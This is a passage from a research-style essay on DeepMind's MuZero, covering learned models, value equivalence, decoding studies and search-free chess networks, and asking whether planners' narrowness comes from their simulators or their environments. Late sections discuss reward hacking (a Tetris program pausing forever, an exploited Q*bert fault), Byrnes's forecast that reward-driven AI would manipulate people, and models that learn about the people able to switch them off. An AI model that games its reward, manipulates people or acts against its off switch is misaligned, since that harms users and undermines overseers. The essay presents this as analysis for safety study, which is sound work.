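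For Go, the hidden state consists of 256 planes of 19 by 19, or 92,416 numbers. A Go position needs only one of three values for each of 361 points, so the hidden state can hold far more than the positions of the stones. The engineers assigned no meaning to these numbers. For Atari, h receives the last 32 screen images and the 32 actions that led to them, and compresses them to planes of 6 by 6. It needs the actions because pressing a button in an Atari game doesn't always change the picture.

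First, h encodes the real position as the root of the tree, and the rest of the search uses only g and f. Selection follows the same formula as in AlphaZero. When selection reaches an untried move, g computes the resulting hidden state, f evaluates it, and the backup step carries the value to the root. Each simulation calls g and f at most once, so a search takes about as much computation as AlphaZero's.

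Atari required two changes to the search. Players collect points throughout the game, so the backup step adds the predicted rewards along the path to the value at its end, discounting by a factor of 0.997 per step. Score ranges also differ widely between games. A perfect game of Pong ends with 21 points, while scores in Atlantis exceed a million. The selection formula needs averages between 0 and 1, so MuZero rescales them using the lowest and highest values found so far in the current search. Using each game's maximum score instead would have required giving the program more knowledge about the games.

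### Training without copying the board

MuZero stores the games it plays, including the search's visit shares for every move. To train on a stored Go game, the program picks a position, say the one after move 60, and the representation function encodes it as s₀. The dynamics function takes s₀ and move 61 of the stored game and returns s₁, then repeats this with each new state and the next move until move 65 gives s₅. The prediction function produces probabilities and a value for each of the six hidden states.

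Training adjusts all three functions together to reduce

the sum over k = 0, …, 5 of (zₖ − vₖ)² − πₖ · log pₖ

plus a small penalty on large weights. Here πₖ is the list of visit shares from the real search k moves after the chosen position, and zₖ is the final result for the player whose turn it was then. Apart from the sum, this is AlphaZero's formula. In Atari the sum has a third term, for the error in the predicted reward. The target for the value also changes, because Atari games are long: it is the points from the next ten steps plus the search's own estimate of what follows.

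The model never receives the board after move 61. Even if that move captured several stones, no term in the formula compares s₁ with the real board. The capture affects training only by changing which moves the later searches rated highly and who won. If s₁ omitted a stone that affected neither, training would not penalize the error. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that the system can "invent, internally, the rules or dynamics that lead to most accurate planning".

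Earlier learned models usually had to reproduce the environment's true state or the whole picture on the screen. According to Schrittwieser and colleagues, this uses most of the model's capacity on details that may not matter. They adopted an alternative called *value equivalence*, in which the total reward along a path through the model must equal the total along the same path in the real environment, and nothing else has to match. *MuZero*, DeepMind's announcement of the journal version (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2020), compares this to knowing that an umbrella will keep you dry without modelling the raindrops.

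MuZero's design therefore gives some support to the rival explanation, that learned planning itself causes narrowness, because training gives the model no incentive to represent anything that doesn't help predict moves, values or rewards. But this doesn't mean that training gives the model an incentive to discard everything else, and only examining trained models can show what they contain.

### The three replacements

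An appendix to the MuZero paper explains what replaced each of the simulator's three functions in the search tree.

The dynamics function g replaces the rules code that computed exact positions. Its output is an approximation, and the next step takes that output as its input, so errors can build up along a line of moves.

MuZero uses the real game to find the legal moves at the root and sets the probabilities of all others to zero. It does not filter moves deeper in the tree. Illegal moves never occur in the stored games, so the network soon learns to give them very low probabilities, which is usually enough to keep them out of the search. A move that the search has not tried starts with an average value of zero, and if an illegal move has a probability of 0.001, its exploration bonus after 800 simulations is still only about 1.25 × 0.001 × √800, or 0.035. Any reasonable legal move scores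 higher. If the search did try an illegal move, g would return some hidden state for it, but no training example determines what that state should be.

The project's lead author describes another option in the comments to Schrittwieser (2020), *MuZero Intuition*. If the environment lets MuZero attempt illegal moves, it learns that they have a low value and avoids them. The environment then has to respond to such moves, for example by scoring them as losses.

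MuZero's search also doesn't treat the end of a game differently from other positions. It always uses the network's value and can continue past checkmate, when no legal moves remain. To make this harmless, training treats a finished game as a state that no further move can change, so the network should predict the same value however far the search continues.

In the earlier example of a search with two moves, AlphaZero's eleventh simulation found a won game below B, and the exact result of 1 raised B's average from 0.62 to about 0.75. MuZero's network has to estimate the value of this state. If it returns 0.9, B's average becomes

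(0.62 + 0.62 + 0.9) / 3 ≈ 0.71

On the next simulation B scores about 1.02 and A about 0.82, so the search goes through B again, as it did with the exact result. If the averages stayed at 0.50 and 0.71, B would receive about 690 of 800 simulations, some 15 fewer than before, so an error of this size hardly matters. But if the network valued the won position at only 0.2, the search would go back to A, and MuZero might miss a win that AlphaZero recognises as soon as its search reaches it.

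### Results in board games and Atari

Schrittwieser and colleagues trained MuZero for a million steps on each game. In the board games, it ran 800 simulations per move in training and in the tests, and AlphaZero ran the same number in the comparison. MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. Its network used 16 blocks of layers for each evaluation, compared with AlphaZero's 20. The researchers suggest that each application of the dynamics function adds to the analysis of a position, and that the tree stores this analysis for later simulations to build on.

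A further test in Go compared the learned model with the exact simulator directly. During training, a search took about 0.1 seconds. The team then gave the fully trained MuZero and AlphaZero more time per move, up to 10 seconds. If small errors in the model had misled the longer searches, MuZero should have fallen behind, but it gained as much from the extra time as AlphaZero did. (DeepMind's announcement extends the range to 50 seconds and puts the total gain at more than 1,000 Elo points.)

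In Atari, MuZero ran 50 simulations per search, because there are at most 18 possible actions. It searched on every fourth frame and repeated the chosen action in between. Its median score over the 57 games was 2,041 per cent and its mean was 4,999 per cent, on a scale where random play is 0 per cent and a human tester is 100 per cent. The previous best program, R2D2, had a median of 1,921 per cent and a mean of 4,025 per cent. R2D2 has no model and does no search, and MuZero beat it in 42 games. Training on each game took 20 billion frames, more than ten years of continuous play at 60 frames per second.

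Despite these averages, MuZero did very badly in some games. In Montezuma's Revenge, where a player must make a long series of correct moves before scoring any points, MuZero scored 0 and the human tester scored 4,753. It also scored 0 in Pitfall, where the human scored 6,464. A learned model can predict only rewards that are the same as or similar to those the system has encountered in play.

More search also helped less in Atari than in Go. Atari scores stopped improving at around 100 simulations, and MuZero played well even with one, which means playing the network's first choice. Schrittwieser and colleagues suspect this is because the model is less accurate in Atari. Bengio's warning that an estimated model is very different from a perfect one seems to hold for Atari, but the difference had no visible effect in Go.

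Planning still helped during training. In the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, the same network learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score when the team trained it with a standard method that uses neither a model nor a search. MuZero learned well even with six simulations per move, too few to try all eight of the game's possible actions.

### What the engineers still supplied

MuZero searched below the root without using the rules of the game, but other parts of the system still relied on them. DeepMind's announcement that MuZero had mastered its games "without rules" therefore applies to only part of the system.

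| Component | AlphaZero | MuZero |
|---|---|---|
| Next position in the search tree | Rules code | Learned |
| Legal moves below the root | Rules code | Learned |
| End of the game in the search tree | Rules code | Learned |
| Legal moves at the root | Rules code | Rules code |
| Training environment and rewards | Rules code | Rules code, or the Atari game program |
| Format of observations and moves | Designed for each game | Designed for each board game; one format for all Atari games |
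| Tree search | Built in | Built in |
| Training | Separate for each game | Separate for each game |

The training environment is the most important of these. MuZero's model approximates the environment's behaviour, so MuZero learned the rules of the board games from examples that the environment's rules code generated.

The encodings also contain knowledge of the rules. A chess move enters the dynamics function as eight planes. One marks the square the piece leaves, two describe the target square and whether it is on the board, and five give the type of promotion, if any. Chess games can also be drawn after fifty moves by each side without a capture or pawn move. MuZero's search isn't given this rule, but the engineers extended the input history from eight positions to 100, enough to cover those moves, so that the model could predict draws correctly.

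The engineers supplied much less for Atari. The program received pixels, the score and a list of actions, in the same format for all 57 games. But they trained a new network for every game, using 40 of Google's specialised chips for each Atari game and more than a thousand for each board game. Like AlphaZero's chess network, a MuZero network trained on chess was useless at Go.

### What MuZero means for the strong form

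MuZero's hidden states could in principle represent things that no board position can, but it played its games about as AlphaZero did, and Schrittwieser and colleagues report no behaviour directed at anything outside those games. If the strong form of the objection were right, MuZero would be wider in scope than AlphaZero. At least as far as behaviour shows, the simulator was therefore not necessary for the narrowness.

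The board games are an easy version of this test because the environment followed the official rules and contained no effects outside them for the model to learn. MuZero was also limited to legal moves, which would have left it few ways to act on anything else it had represented. These results refute the idea that a planner becomes less narrow just because its model is learned, but they can't show what a learned model would do with a broader environment.

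Atari is a somewhat harder test because the game programs contain faults. A fault in Q\*bert, for example, earned the network of Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter nearly a million points. MuZero averaged 72,276 points in Q\*bert, so it can't have used this fault in more than a small fraction of its games. R2D2, which has no model, averaged 408,850. A learned model evidently isn't enough to find such faults, because the system still has to come across them while exploring.

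A defender of the objection can reply that engineers only moved the hand-written rules from the search to the training environment, and that MuZero is still narrow because of the engineers, since it learned to imitate those rules. This is correct about MuZero, but accepting it means giving up the strong form of the objection. If a planner stays narrow because its environment contains only a game, then the simulator inside the search was not the decisive cause, and only the weak form remains.

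It also matters little that somebody wrote the environment by hand. Commercial programmers wrote the Atari games decades before MuZero, with no intention of confining an AI system. MuZero stayed within these games because there was almost nothing else in its environment. The defender's reply therefore implies that a MuZero trained in an environment containing people, computers and its own off switch would model those too, if they affected its rewards. The 2019 experiments did not test this.

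### Marcus's forecast

MuZero has less built-in knowledge (k in Marcus's formula) than AlphaZero because it doesn't use supplied game rules within its search tree. In this respect, Marcus was wrong to forecast that one system for Atari and board games would need more built-in machinery.

Marcus's prediction was more accurate about built-in algorithms (a). MuZero has a tree search that the 2015 Atari system lacked, and it has procedures that AlphaZero lacked for rewards during the game, discounting and scores without a fixed scale. However, these additions are general, and none contains knowledge about a particular game. Marcus had also thought that tree search was of little value in the Atari games, but in the Ms. Pac-Man experiment, training with search gave much better results.

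Engineers wrote MuZero's tree search, as they had written AlphaGo's. MuZero learned to predict what follows from a move, but its designers decided that it would plan and how it would compare possible futures. It is therefore evidence about planners that learn their model of the world, but not about systems that learn to look ahead.

### Successors trained on one task at a time

The original dynamics function returns a single next state for each move. In a dice game, MuZero could learn that a throw wins half the time and value it at 0.5, but its search could not plan different replies to a six and a one. *‘MuZero’ directory*, a bibliography on gwern.net, lists Stochastic MuZero, an extension by Antonoglou and colleagues (2022) for environments that involve chance. It also lists work by Mandhane and colleagues (2022) that used MuZero to control the data rate in video compression, a practical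 task outside board games.

Robots posed another problem, because a joint can turn by any angle and a search can't try infinitely many actions. *Iterative Gumbel Planning for Continuous Control* (2026) describes the solution from 2021, Sampled MuZero, which draws a few candidate actions from the policy and searches only among those. The 2026 paper's own method divides each joint's range into steps. It controls simulated dogs and humanoids, though it trains on several tasks together.

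The 2019 paper included a variant that needs less experience, MuZero Reanalyze, which repeats the search on stored games with the newest network to get fresh training targets without playing. With 200 million frames per game, a hundredth of the full amount, it reached a median of 731 per cent. Other researchers developed descendants of MuZero that need even less. The Atari 100k benchmark allows only 400,000 frames, or just under two hours of play, in each of 26 games. According to *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025), EfficientZero V2 had the best results on this benchmark. It is a descendant of MuZero and still chooses its actions by tree search.

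Two further papers from 2025 changed the search itself. *OptionZero* lets MuZero plan with *options*, which are learned sequences of actions that count as one step. *TransZero* uses a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to expand many parts of the tree at once. *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (2026) notes that MuZero's complexity has held back formal study, and it examines the same way of learning hidden states in much simpler control problems with linear dynamics and random noise.

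The 2026 system COMET is more relevant to the rival explanation. In *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and colleagues (2026) replaced MuZero's single hidden state with a set of *slots*, each meant to represent one object in the picture. COMET's training penalises errors in the predicted slots, so its model must keep track of every object, including those that don't affect the reward. The policy and value networks then give each object a learned relevance score and largely ignore those with low scores. MuZero's model can drop irrelevant parts of the environment because its designers, unlike COMET's, included no penalty for doing so.

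On eight tasks, COMET had a higher average score early in training than the systems it was compared with. It did best on tasks that required telling one target apart from several distractors. It did not lead in lifting a block with a simulated robot arm. Vakhitov and colleagues think this is partly because the component that identifies objects sometimes merged a cube with the background. Researchers had trained that component beforehand on images from random play and then frozen it, so the planner could not correct the mistake.

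Engineers still chose the actions, observation format and reward for each of these systems to suit its task. The systems show that planning with a learned model works well beyond board games, but they are no harder a test of the objection than MuZero.

### Byrnes on MuZero as a guide to future AI

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, uses MuZero for a different argument in *Foom & Doom 2*. He expects "brain-like AGI" to replace today's language models. These systems would use the same algorithmic tricks as the human brain and could invent science and technology on their own. He thinks their safety profile will have "more in common with MuZero than with LLMs", though it won't be exactly like either.

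Byrnes's reason is that language models and MuZero acquire skilled behaviour differently. A language model first trains on human text, and he attributes about 99 per cent of its skilled behaviour to imitating that text, which also gives it human habits such as politeness. MuZero imitates no one and chooses moves that its search predicts will lead to reward. A future system of this type would have no kindness copied from people, and Byrnes expects it to manipulate them as it would any other complicated mechanism unless its designers found a way to write kindness into the reward. He adds that rewards are computer code, which a system can satisfy in unintended ways. One of his examples is PlayFun, a program that paused Tetris indefinitely so that it would never lose.

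MuZero never behaved like this towards people because its environment contained none. Byrnes's comparison is about where a planner's goals come from, and it is alarming only if the planner also has a wide scope, so the objection examined here matters to his argument. If the weak form is right that MuZero's narrowness comes from its environment, the same algorithm would lose that narrowness in the real world.

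The rival explanation is less reassuring than it might seem. In Go, a model that keeps only what helps to predict reward can leave out everything except the game. In most real tasks, however, people can help, interfere, change the reward or switch the machine off, so a model would have to include them to predict reward accurately.

The forecast also depends on a type of AI that nobody has built yet. Byrnes calls the example behind his figure of 99 per cent "somewhat-made-up". He also says that language models could become more like MuZero if reinforcement learning accounted for more of their abilities, and that he would then worry more about them too.

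## What MuZero's learned models contain: studies from 2020 on

MuZero did nothing outside its games, but its model might still contain things from outside the game that it had no use for, as the strong form of the objection would suggest. The model might instead leave out parts of the game, as the rival explanation predicts. Since 2020, researchers have worked out which models can satisfy MuZero's training objective and compared trained models with the real games.

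### Value equivalence

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made precise the idea that a model only has to get rewards right. Take a policy π, meaning any rule for choosing moves, and a function v that gives every position a number. Looking one step ahead gives each position s a new number:

T v(s) = the average of r + γ · v(s′)

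Here r is the reward for the next move, s′ is the position that follows and γ is the discount per step. The average covers the moves π might choose and any chance events. A model is *value equivalent* to the real environment, for a given set of policies and functions, if both produce the same new numbers for all of them.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, simplified the condition so that it needs only a set of policies:

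ṽ(s) = v(s) for every policy in the set and every position s

v(s) is the total discounted reward a player following the policy can expect from s in the real environment, and ṽ(s) is the total the model predicts. The model does not have to match the environment in any other way.

In the video game from the earlier example, the screen also shows the computer's temperature, which has no influence on play. The player stands next to a coin. Moving right collects the coin, earns one point and ends the game, while waiting earns nothing. Two screens are identical except that one shows 40 degrees and the other 60. A player who always moves right expects 1 point from either screen, and a player who always waits expects 0. With a discount of 0.9, a player who moves right half the time expects about 0.91 from either. A model can therefore merge the two screens into one hidden state and still predict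 the exact value for all three players. Grimm and colleagues prove more generally that if a feature of the environment, such as the background of an image, never affects the values, a model can predict anything about it without making planning worse.

How much a model may merge depends on the policies in the set. If the temperature never changes, a player who moves right only below 50 degrees expects 1 point from the cooler screen and none from the hotter one. The merged model is wrong about this player, but a system can play the game perfectly without ever considering such a policy. Grimm and colleagues show, for a simplified version of MuZero's loss and under a mild assumption, that training limits the value error for a single policy, the one MuZero currently plays by. But their guarantee that the best play in the model is also the best play in reality requires correct values for every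 policy that always makes the same choice in the same position.

A value-equivalent model can also have incorrect rules. In Four Rooms, a small grid world, Grimm and colleagues examined a model in which the player often moved diagonally, which the real environment doesn't allow. The errors balanced out, so the model still gave the correct value for every policy, and it contained nothing from outside the grid.

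A perfect model of the environment is also value equivalent, so a value-equivalent model can leave details out but doesn't have to. Leaving them out can help when capacity is limited. In their 2020 experiments, Grimm and colleagues limited the size of their models and trained some for value equivalence and others to predict every transition. They used Four Rooms, a game of catching a falling object, and Cart Pole, where the player keeps a pole upright on a moving cart. The models trained for value equivalence led to better play, often by a wide margin when capacity was tight. This supports the remark in *Chess bots do not have goals* about wasted compute, at least for small networks, but it is weaker evidence about large networks with capacity to spare.

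### Decoding the hidden states

Researchers can find out what a hidden state contains by training a *decoder*, a network that turns the state back into a picture. Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021) did this in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* for two games from Procgen, a collection of Atari-like games with computer-generated levels. They kept the decoder's training from changing the rest of MuZero, so it could not affect what the hidden states contained. In the game Chaser, the decoder recovered the character's position precisely from the hidden state for the current screen, but could not recover it from the state the model predicted five steps ahead. A version of MuZero that was also trained to reproduce the picture kept track of the character.

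This is the most direct evidence that a model trained only on rewards, values and moves can leave out parts of the game. The model had lost the character's position, which matters a great deal for the score. Anand and colleagues suggest that in complex environments, reward alone may be too weak a signal for learning even the parts that matter for the task. Their evidence comes from inspecting pictures decoded from the model, and a decoder can miss information that is present in some other form.

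In *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024, revised 2025), Guei, Ju and colleagues decoded hidden states in 9 by 9 Go, Gomoku (five in a row), Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. Unlike Anand and colleagues, they let the decoder's training shape the hidden states, so their results can't show what an ordinary MuZero would leave out. The extra training didn't change playing strength much. In Breakout, for example, the agent averaged 359 points with the decoder and 383 without.

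In Go and Gomoku, the decoded boards were mostly accurate for positions from late in training. They stayed recognisable for several predicted moves and were blurred after twenty. The Atari pictures were worse. In Breakout, the decoder left out the ball even when reconstructing the current screen, although the player loses a life by missing it. The ball covers very few pixels, so omitting it barely affects the picture's average error. The hidden state may still have contained the ball, because the ball's position helps to predict the score. Anand and colleagues added a penalty for the worst pixel to keep their decoders from omitting such small details.

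Guei and colleagues also decoded positions inside a Gomoku search tree. Legal positions came out clearly, but positions after an illegal move, such as a stone on an occupied point, or after the end of the game were blurred. In one line of play, White completed five in a row after Black had already won, and the model's value still favoured Black. On average, the values stayed accurate for about ten moves past the end of the game.

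MuZero's search tree thus contains positions that a rules simulator would never return. In this limited sense, the strong form is right that removing the simulator removes a limit on what the search can consider. But these positions are garbled continuations of a Gomoku game, and the study found nothing in them about the computer or the opponent as a person.

### Accuracy away from familiar play

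He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, tested whether trained models really are value equivalent. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, 30 on a version of Lunar Lander without chance events, in which the player lands a spacecraft, and 20 on Breakout. From a given state, they chose a sequence of h actions and calculated the real total reward

r₀ + γ · r₁ + … + γʰ⁻¹ · rₕ₋₁

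and compared it with the total that the model predicted for the same actions.

The predictions were almost exact over very short sequences, but the error grew as the sequences got longer, up to ten steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and five in Breakout. It grew even when the agent's own policy chose the actions, so the models were not fully value equivalent even for the policy that had gathered their training data.

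He and colleagues then ranked all possible sequences of eight actions in Cart Pole, and of four in the other two games, by how likely the agent was to choose them. The less likely a sequence was, the larger the model's error. A model was also most accurate about the policy that the agent followed at the same stage of training, and in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models were very inaccurate about the agent's later policies. This limits planning, because a search can't find a better way to play if the model doesn't predict that it is better.

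MuZero's search normally avoids the worst of these errors because it concentrates on moves to which the policy network gives a high probability. Researchers call these probabilities the *policy prior*. To see how much depends on them, He and colleagues gave all moves equal probability and replaced the value network with random playouts inside the learned model. The search then failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. In Cart Pole it worked to some extent, but much worse than the same search on an exact simulator. With the policy prior restored, planning improved on the policy network's own play in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, though only modestly, and did not improve on it in Breakout. (This was a weakened search. With its value network, MuZero played substantially better than the policy network alone in all three games.)

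The policy prior can exclude a move almost entirely. Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 0.99 and move B 0.01, and the search values A at 0.5. Because an untried move starts with a value of 0, the search would not try B until after about 1,600 simulations. That is twice as many as MuZero ran even in board games, so it would never explore what follows B unless the random noise added during training raised B's probability.

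If B had an effect outside ordinary play, the search would rarely find it, even if the model could predict it correctly. This supports part of the rival explanation, because MuZero's policy prior, which it learned in training, keeps its planning close to what has worked before. But AlphaZero also has a policy prior, so this source of narrowness doesn't depend on whether the model is learned.

### Putting the exact simulator back

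*On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) measured what the search contributes at each stage. The study used eight tasks: the Atari games Ms. Pacman and Hero, Minipacman (a simplified Pacman with generated mazes), the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, 9 by 9 Go, and three tasks that involve controlling a simulated body. In the table, 0 per cent is the performance of an untrained network and 100 per cent is that of the full MuZero.

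| Use of the full search | Median performance |
|---|---|
| None; training targets come from one step of look-ahead | 46.7% |
| Computing training targets only | 68.5% |
| Choosing moves during training only | 66.7% |
| Both of these | 90.3% |
| Both, and choosing moves after training | 100% |

Most of the benefit of planning therefore ends up in the trained networks. In a separate comparison on seven of the tasks, excluding Go, switching off the search after training lowered performance by only 7.4 percentage points. Agents that searched only two steps ahead during training still performed reasonably well, even in Go and Sokoban.

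Hamrick and colleagues also let trained MuZero agents search with the exact simulator instead of the learned model. Across the tasks, this raised the median score by only about two percentage points over the normal agent. The exception was Ms. Pacman, where the score more than doubled with 625 simulations. But the comparison was not entirely fair, because the simulator contains information that the agent's few input frames don't reveal, such as when the ghosts will stop being edible.

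An exact simulator also helped little when the search reached unfamiliar positions. Hamrick and colleagues tried breadth-first search, which works through all the moves in order and ignores the policy prior. Performance collapsed, even with the simulator. The value network was the only learned part this search used, so the errors must have come from it. It had trained on positions from the agent's own games and misjudged positions that followed unlikely moves. AlphaGo's value network had the same kind of problem with an unfamiliar komi.

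The Minipacman experiments support the same conclusion. Agents trained on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and then played in mazes of a different type. Planning with the learned model helped very slightly up to 125 simulations, but beyond that scores fell sharply. Planning with the exact simulator helped more, particularly for agents that had trained on few mazes, but scores levelled off well below what an agent could reach by training on the new mazes. Most of the narrowness in competence was in the policy and value networks, so neither removing the simulator nor restoring it could change it much.

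MuZero plays well even though its model loses accuracy after a few steps. Guei and colleagues found that its search partly compensates by averaging the model's value predictions. In Go, the model overestimated some values and underestimated others, so an average over 15 or 30 predicted steps had a much smaller error than a single late prediction. Go and Gomoku agents kept improving with larger searches, but performance in Breakout and Ms. Pacman fell once the search reached thousands of simulations, presumably because the errors no longer cancelled out.

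### New levels and new tasks

If training on reward leaves useful information out of a model, a model that also learns to predict other things should perform better in unfamiliar situations. Anand and colleagues tested this on all 16 Procgen games by training agents on 500 levels of each game and then testing them on levels they had never seen. They compared MuZero with Q-learning, a standard method that learns the value of each action without a model. They also gave three versions of MuZero an additional *self-supervised* task, which takes its training targets from the observations rather than the reward. One version learned to reconstruct the picture, a contrastive version learned to tell the real next frames from unrelated ones, and a self-predictive version learned to predict its own later hidden states.

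| Agent | Mean score on unseen levels (0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.36 |
| Q-learning that also trains a model | 0.45 |
| MuZero | 0.50 |
| MuZero, reproducing the picture | 0.57 |
| MuZero, contrastive | 0.63 |
| MuZero, self-predictive | 0.64 |

With the additional tasks, the model learned information that it had not learned from reward alone, and this information helped on new levels. The benefit also depended on the variety of the training levels. Self-supervision made almost no difference with only 10 levels but helped a great deal with 100 or more. For levels of the same game, then, there is some support for the rival explanation that MuZero's usual training produced a narrower model than the environment allowed.

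The results on new tasks are less clear. Meta-World is a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm. Each new task has a new reward, for example for pushing an object instead of picking it up. After training on ten tasks, MuZero succeeded in 97.6 per cent of attempts at those tasks and 26.5 per cent of attempts at new ones. With 45 training tasks, the figures were 77.2 and 17.7 per cent. Anand and colleagues suggest that value-equivalent models may be badly suited to new tasks because they over-represent what mattered in the old ones.

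If this were the main problem, training the model to reproduce the picture should have helped, since that makes it keep information regardless of the reward. But success on new tasks hardly changed with this training, reaching 25.0 per cent for agents trained on ten tasks and 18.5 per cent for those trained on 45. Another possible cause, which Anand and colleagues mention, is that the agent must still find out what the new task rewards. An agent that doesn't know whether to push or lift will often fail even with a perfect model. The poor results on new tasks show that MuZero's competence is narrow, but they are weak evidence that its model is the reason.

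Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) note in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* that several successors of MuZero add a self-predictive task to training on reward, values and moves. Any narrowing caused by training only to predict reward should be weaker in these systems.

Voelcker and colleagues also found that MuZero's loss can teach a model the wrong values if the model makes random predictions. Suppose a move wins 60 per cent of the time, so that its value is 0.6, and the model must predict either a win (1) or a loss (0), choosing a win with probability q. The average squared difference between a prediction and the actual result is

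0.4 · q + 0.6 · (1 − q) = 0.6 − 0.2 · q

This is smallest at q = 1, so training leads the model to predict that the move always wins. The original MuZero avoids this problem because its model returns a single hidden state, and the network can give that state the value 0.6. Voelcker and colleagues prove that such a model can be enough to predict values one step ahead even when the environment involves chance, and they derive a correction for models that make random predictions.

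### Things outside the game that affect the reward

Reward prediction can broaden a model as well as narrow it. In the coin example, suppose the game crashes half the time at 90 degrees before the player can move. Choosing to move right then earns an average of 1 point at 40 degrees and 0.5 at 90. If the two screens are equally common and the model treats them as the same, its best single prediction is 0.75, which is off by 0.25 for each screen. Training can remove this error only by making the model distinguish the two temperatures, even though temperature is not part of the game's official rules.

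*Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* proves something similar for linear control problems with a quadratic cost. A model trained only to predict costs, in the style of MuZero, learns a nearly optimal representation of the state and yields a nearly optimal controller. The proof assumes that every part of the state eventually affects the cost. A part with no immediate effect still meets this assumption if it affects the cost later, as heat does when it builds up for several steps before causing a crash.

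In the proof, the learner gathers data with random control inputs, which set every part of the system in motion, whereas MuZero mainly plays moves it already favours. If something outside the game affected the reward only after an unusual series of moves, MuZero might never encounter it. The effect must also be observable, at least indirectly. For example, MuZero can't learn exactly when the ghosts in Ms. Pacman will stop being edible if its input doesn't show this, however much the timing matters for the score.

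A broader environment would leave a model less freedom to omit things. In the 2020 paper, Grimm and colleagues prove that the set of acceptable models shrinks as one adds policies and functions, until only a perfect model remains. The 2021 version can leave several acceptable models even when it covers all policies, but they must all give the correct values. If people can interrupt a system's work and the system can observe this coming, every acceptable model would therefore have to account for them.

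The experiments tested only part of this argument. They showed that reward-trained models lose detail, that their errors grow as play becomes less familiar, and that the policy prior keeps the search where the errors are smaller. No experiment tested whether the hidden states drop a feature known to be irrelevant, so the claim that training discards whatever doesn't affect reward is still an inference. The proof for linear systems supports the claim that MuZero would keep something from outside the game that does affect reward, but this is also an inference, because all the environments contained only a game or a simulated body.

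Researchers could test both inferences by adding two gauges to the screen of an Atari game, one that warns of a crash and one that has no effect, and training an ordinary MuZero on it. They could then try to recover both gauges several steps ahead, using a decoder that reads the hidden states without shaping them, like the one Anand and colleagues used. Recovering only the gauge that warns of a crash would support both inferences. Recovering both gauges would count against the rival explanation, because training would have kept information that never helped to predict reward.

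## Game-playing networks without a search program, 2017 to 2026

MuZero learned the rules but kept AlphaZero's hand-written search. The opposite experiment is to drop the search and let a network choose its moves directly. Its choice is then no longer limited to lines of play worked out by rules code, so if the strong form of the objection is right, the network should have a wider scope. The experiment can also test whether a network can learn to look ahead by itself, which MuZero could not test because its search was hand-written.

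### What a network loses without its search

AlphaZero's network gives every move a probability, so it can play without search by choosing the most probable move. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) measured how much weaker this makes it at chess. They ran a tournament with 400 games between each pair of players, including AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that follows AlphaZero's method. Both programs played in three versions: with the policy network alone, with the value network choosing the legal move that led to the position it rated highest, and with a search of 400 simulations.

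| Tournament Elo | Policy network alone | Value network, one move ahead | Full search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

AlphaZero's search is worth 693 points over its policy network. A player that far behind can expect to score

1 / (1 + 10^(693/400)) ≈ 0.018

or about 2 per cent of the points. But a better network can make up for much of a missing search. Leela's policy network alone came within 180 points of AlphaZero with search.

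The gap is even larger in Go. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) estimates the strength of KataGo, an open-source Go program of the same type. Its network alone plays like a weak professional, with a rating of about 2,738 on a scale for human players. Eight simulations per move add some 325 points, and 512 add about 1,762, which puts the program more than 600 points above the best human. Between these two settings, each doubling of the search adds roughly 240 points. The estimates for KataGo with search are based on games between versions of KataGo and on the assumption that rating differences add up.

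KataGo's network therefore needs some search to be superhuman. Removing the search makes the network play worse but does not obviously change its scope, since it still takes in a position and returns probabilities for moves. A defender of the strong form can still reply that AlphaZero's network is narrow because of the searches it learned from.

### A chess network trained on Stockfish's judgements

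Ruoss and colleagues also built a chess player that doesn't search. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position, spending 50 milliseconds on each move. This produced 15.3 billion labelled examples, and the labelling would have taken a single computer about 24 years. They trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict Stockfish's estimates.

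The network takes in a position and a move, both written as text, and divides its prediction among 128 ranges of winning chances. If pᵢ is the probability it gives to range i, and zᵢ is the winning chance that range stands for, then the value of the move is

Q = p₁ · z₁ + p₂ · z₂ + … + p₁₂₈ · z₁₂₈

The program calculates Q for every legal move and plays the one with the highest value. It reached a blitz rating of 2,895 against humans on Lichess, which is grandmaster level, and solved 95.4 per cent of 10,000 chess puzzles. Fewer than 2 per cent of the puzzle positions were in its training data, so memorization can't explain the puzzle result. In the tournament its Elo was 2,299, far above AlphaZero's policy network but 412 points below Stockfish at the setting used to label its training data.

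The network's rating against other programs on Lichess was only 2,299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that humans resign lost games while programs play on, that human and program ratings are hard to compare, and that programs more reliably punish the network's occasional tactical blunders. The network also has trouble finishing won games. When many moves win, they all fall into the top range of win probability, and the network may switch between plans. The researchers therefore let Stockfish choose among the network's top five moves when both Stockfish and the network gave all five a win probability above 99 per cent. They also added a check for draws by threefold repetition, which the network can't recognise because it receives only the current position.

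The program still depends on the rules of chess in several ways. It gets its list of legal moves from rules code. Without that list, the network would nearly always choose an illegal move, because its training included no illegal moves and so the values it gives them are arbitrary. A smaller version trained to predict Stockfish's best move, rather than to rate given moves, chose a legal move at least 99.5 per cent of the time. Above all, the labels came from Stockfish, which searches over hand-written rules, so the network can play without searching a simulator only because another program searched one beforehand.

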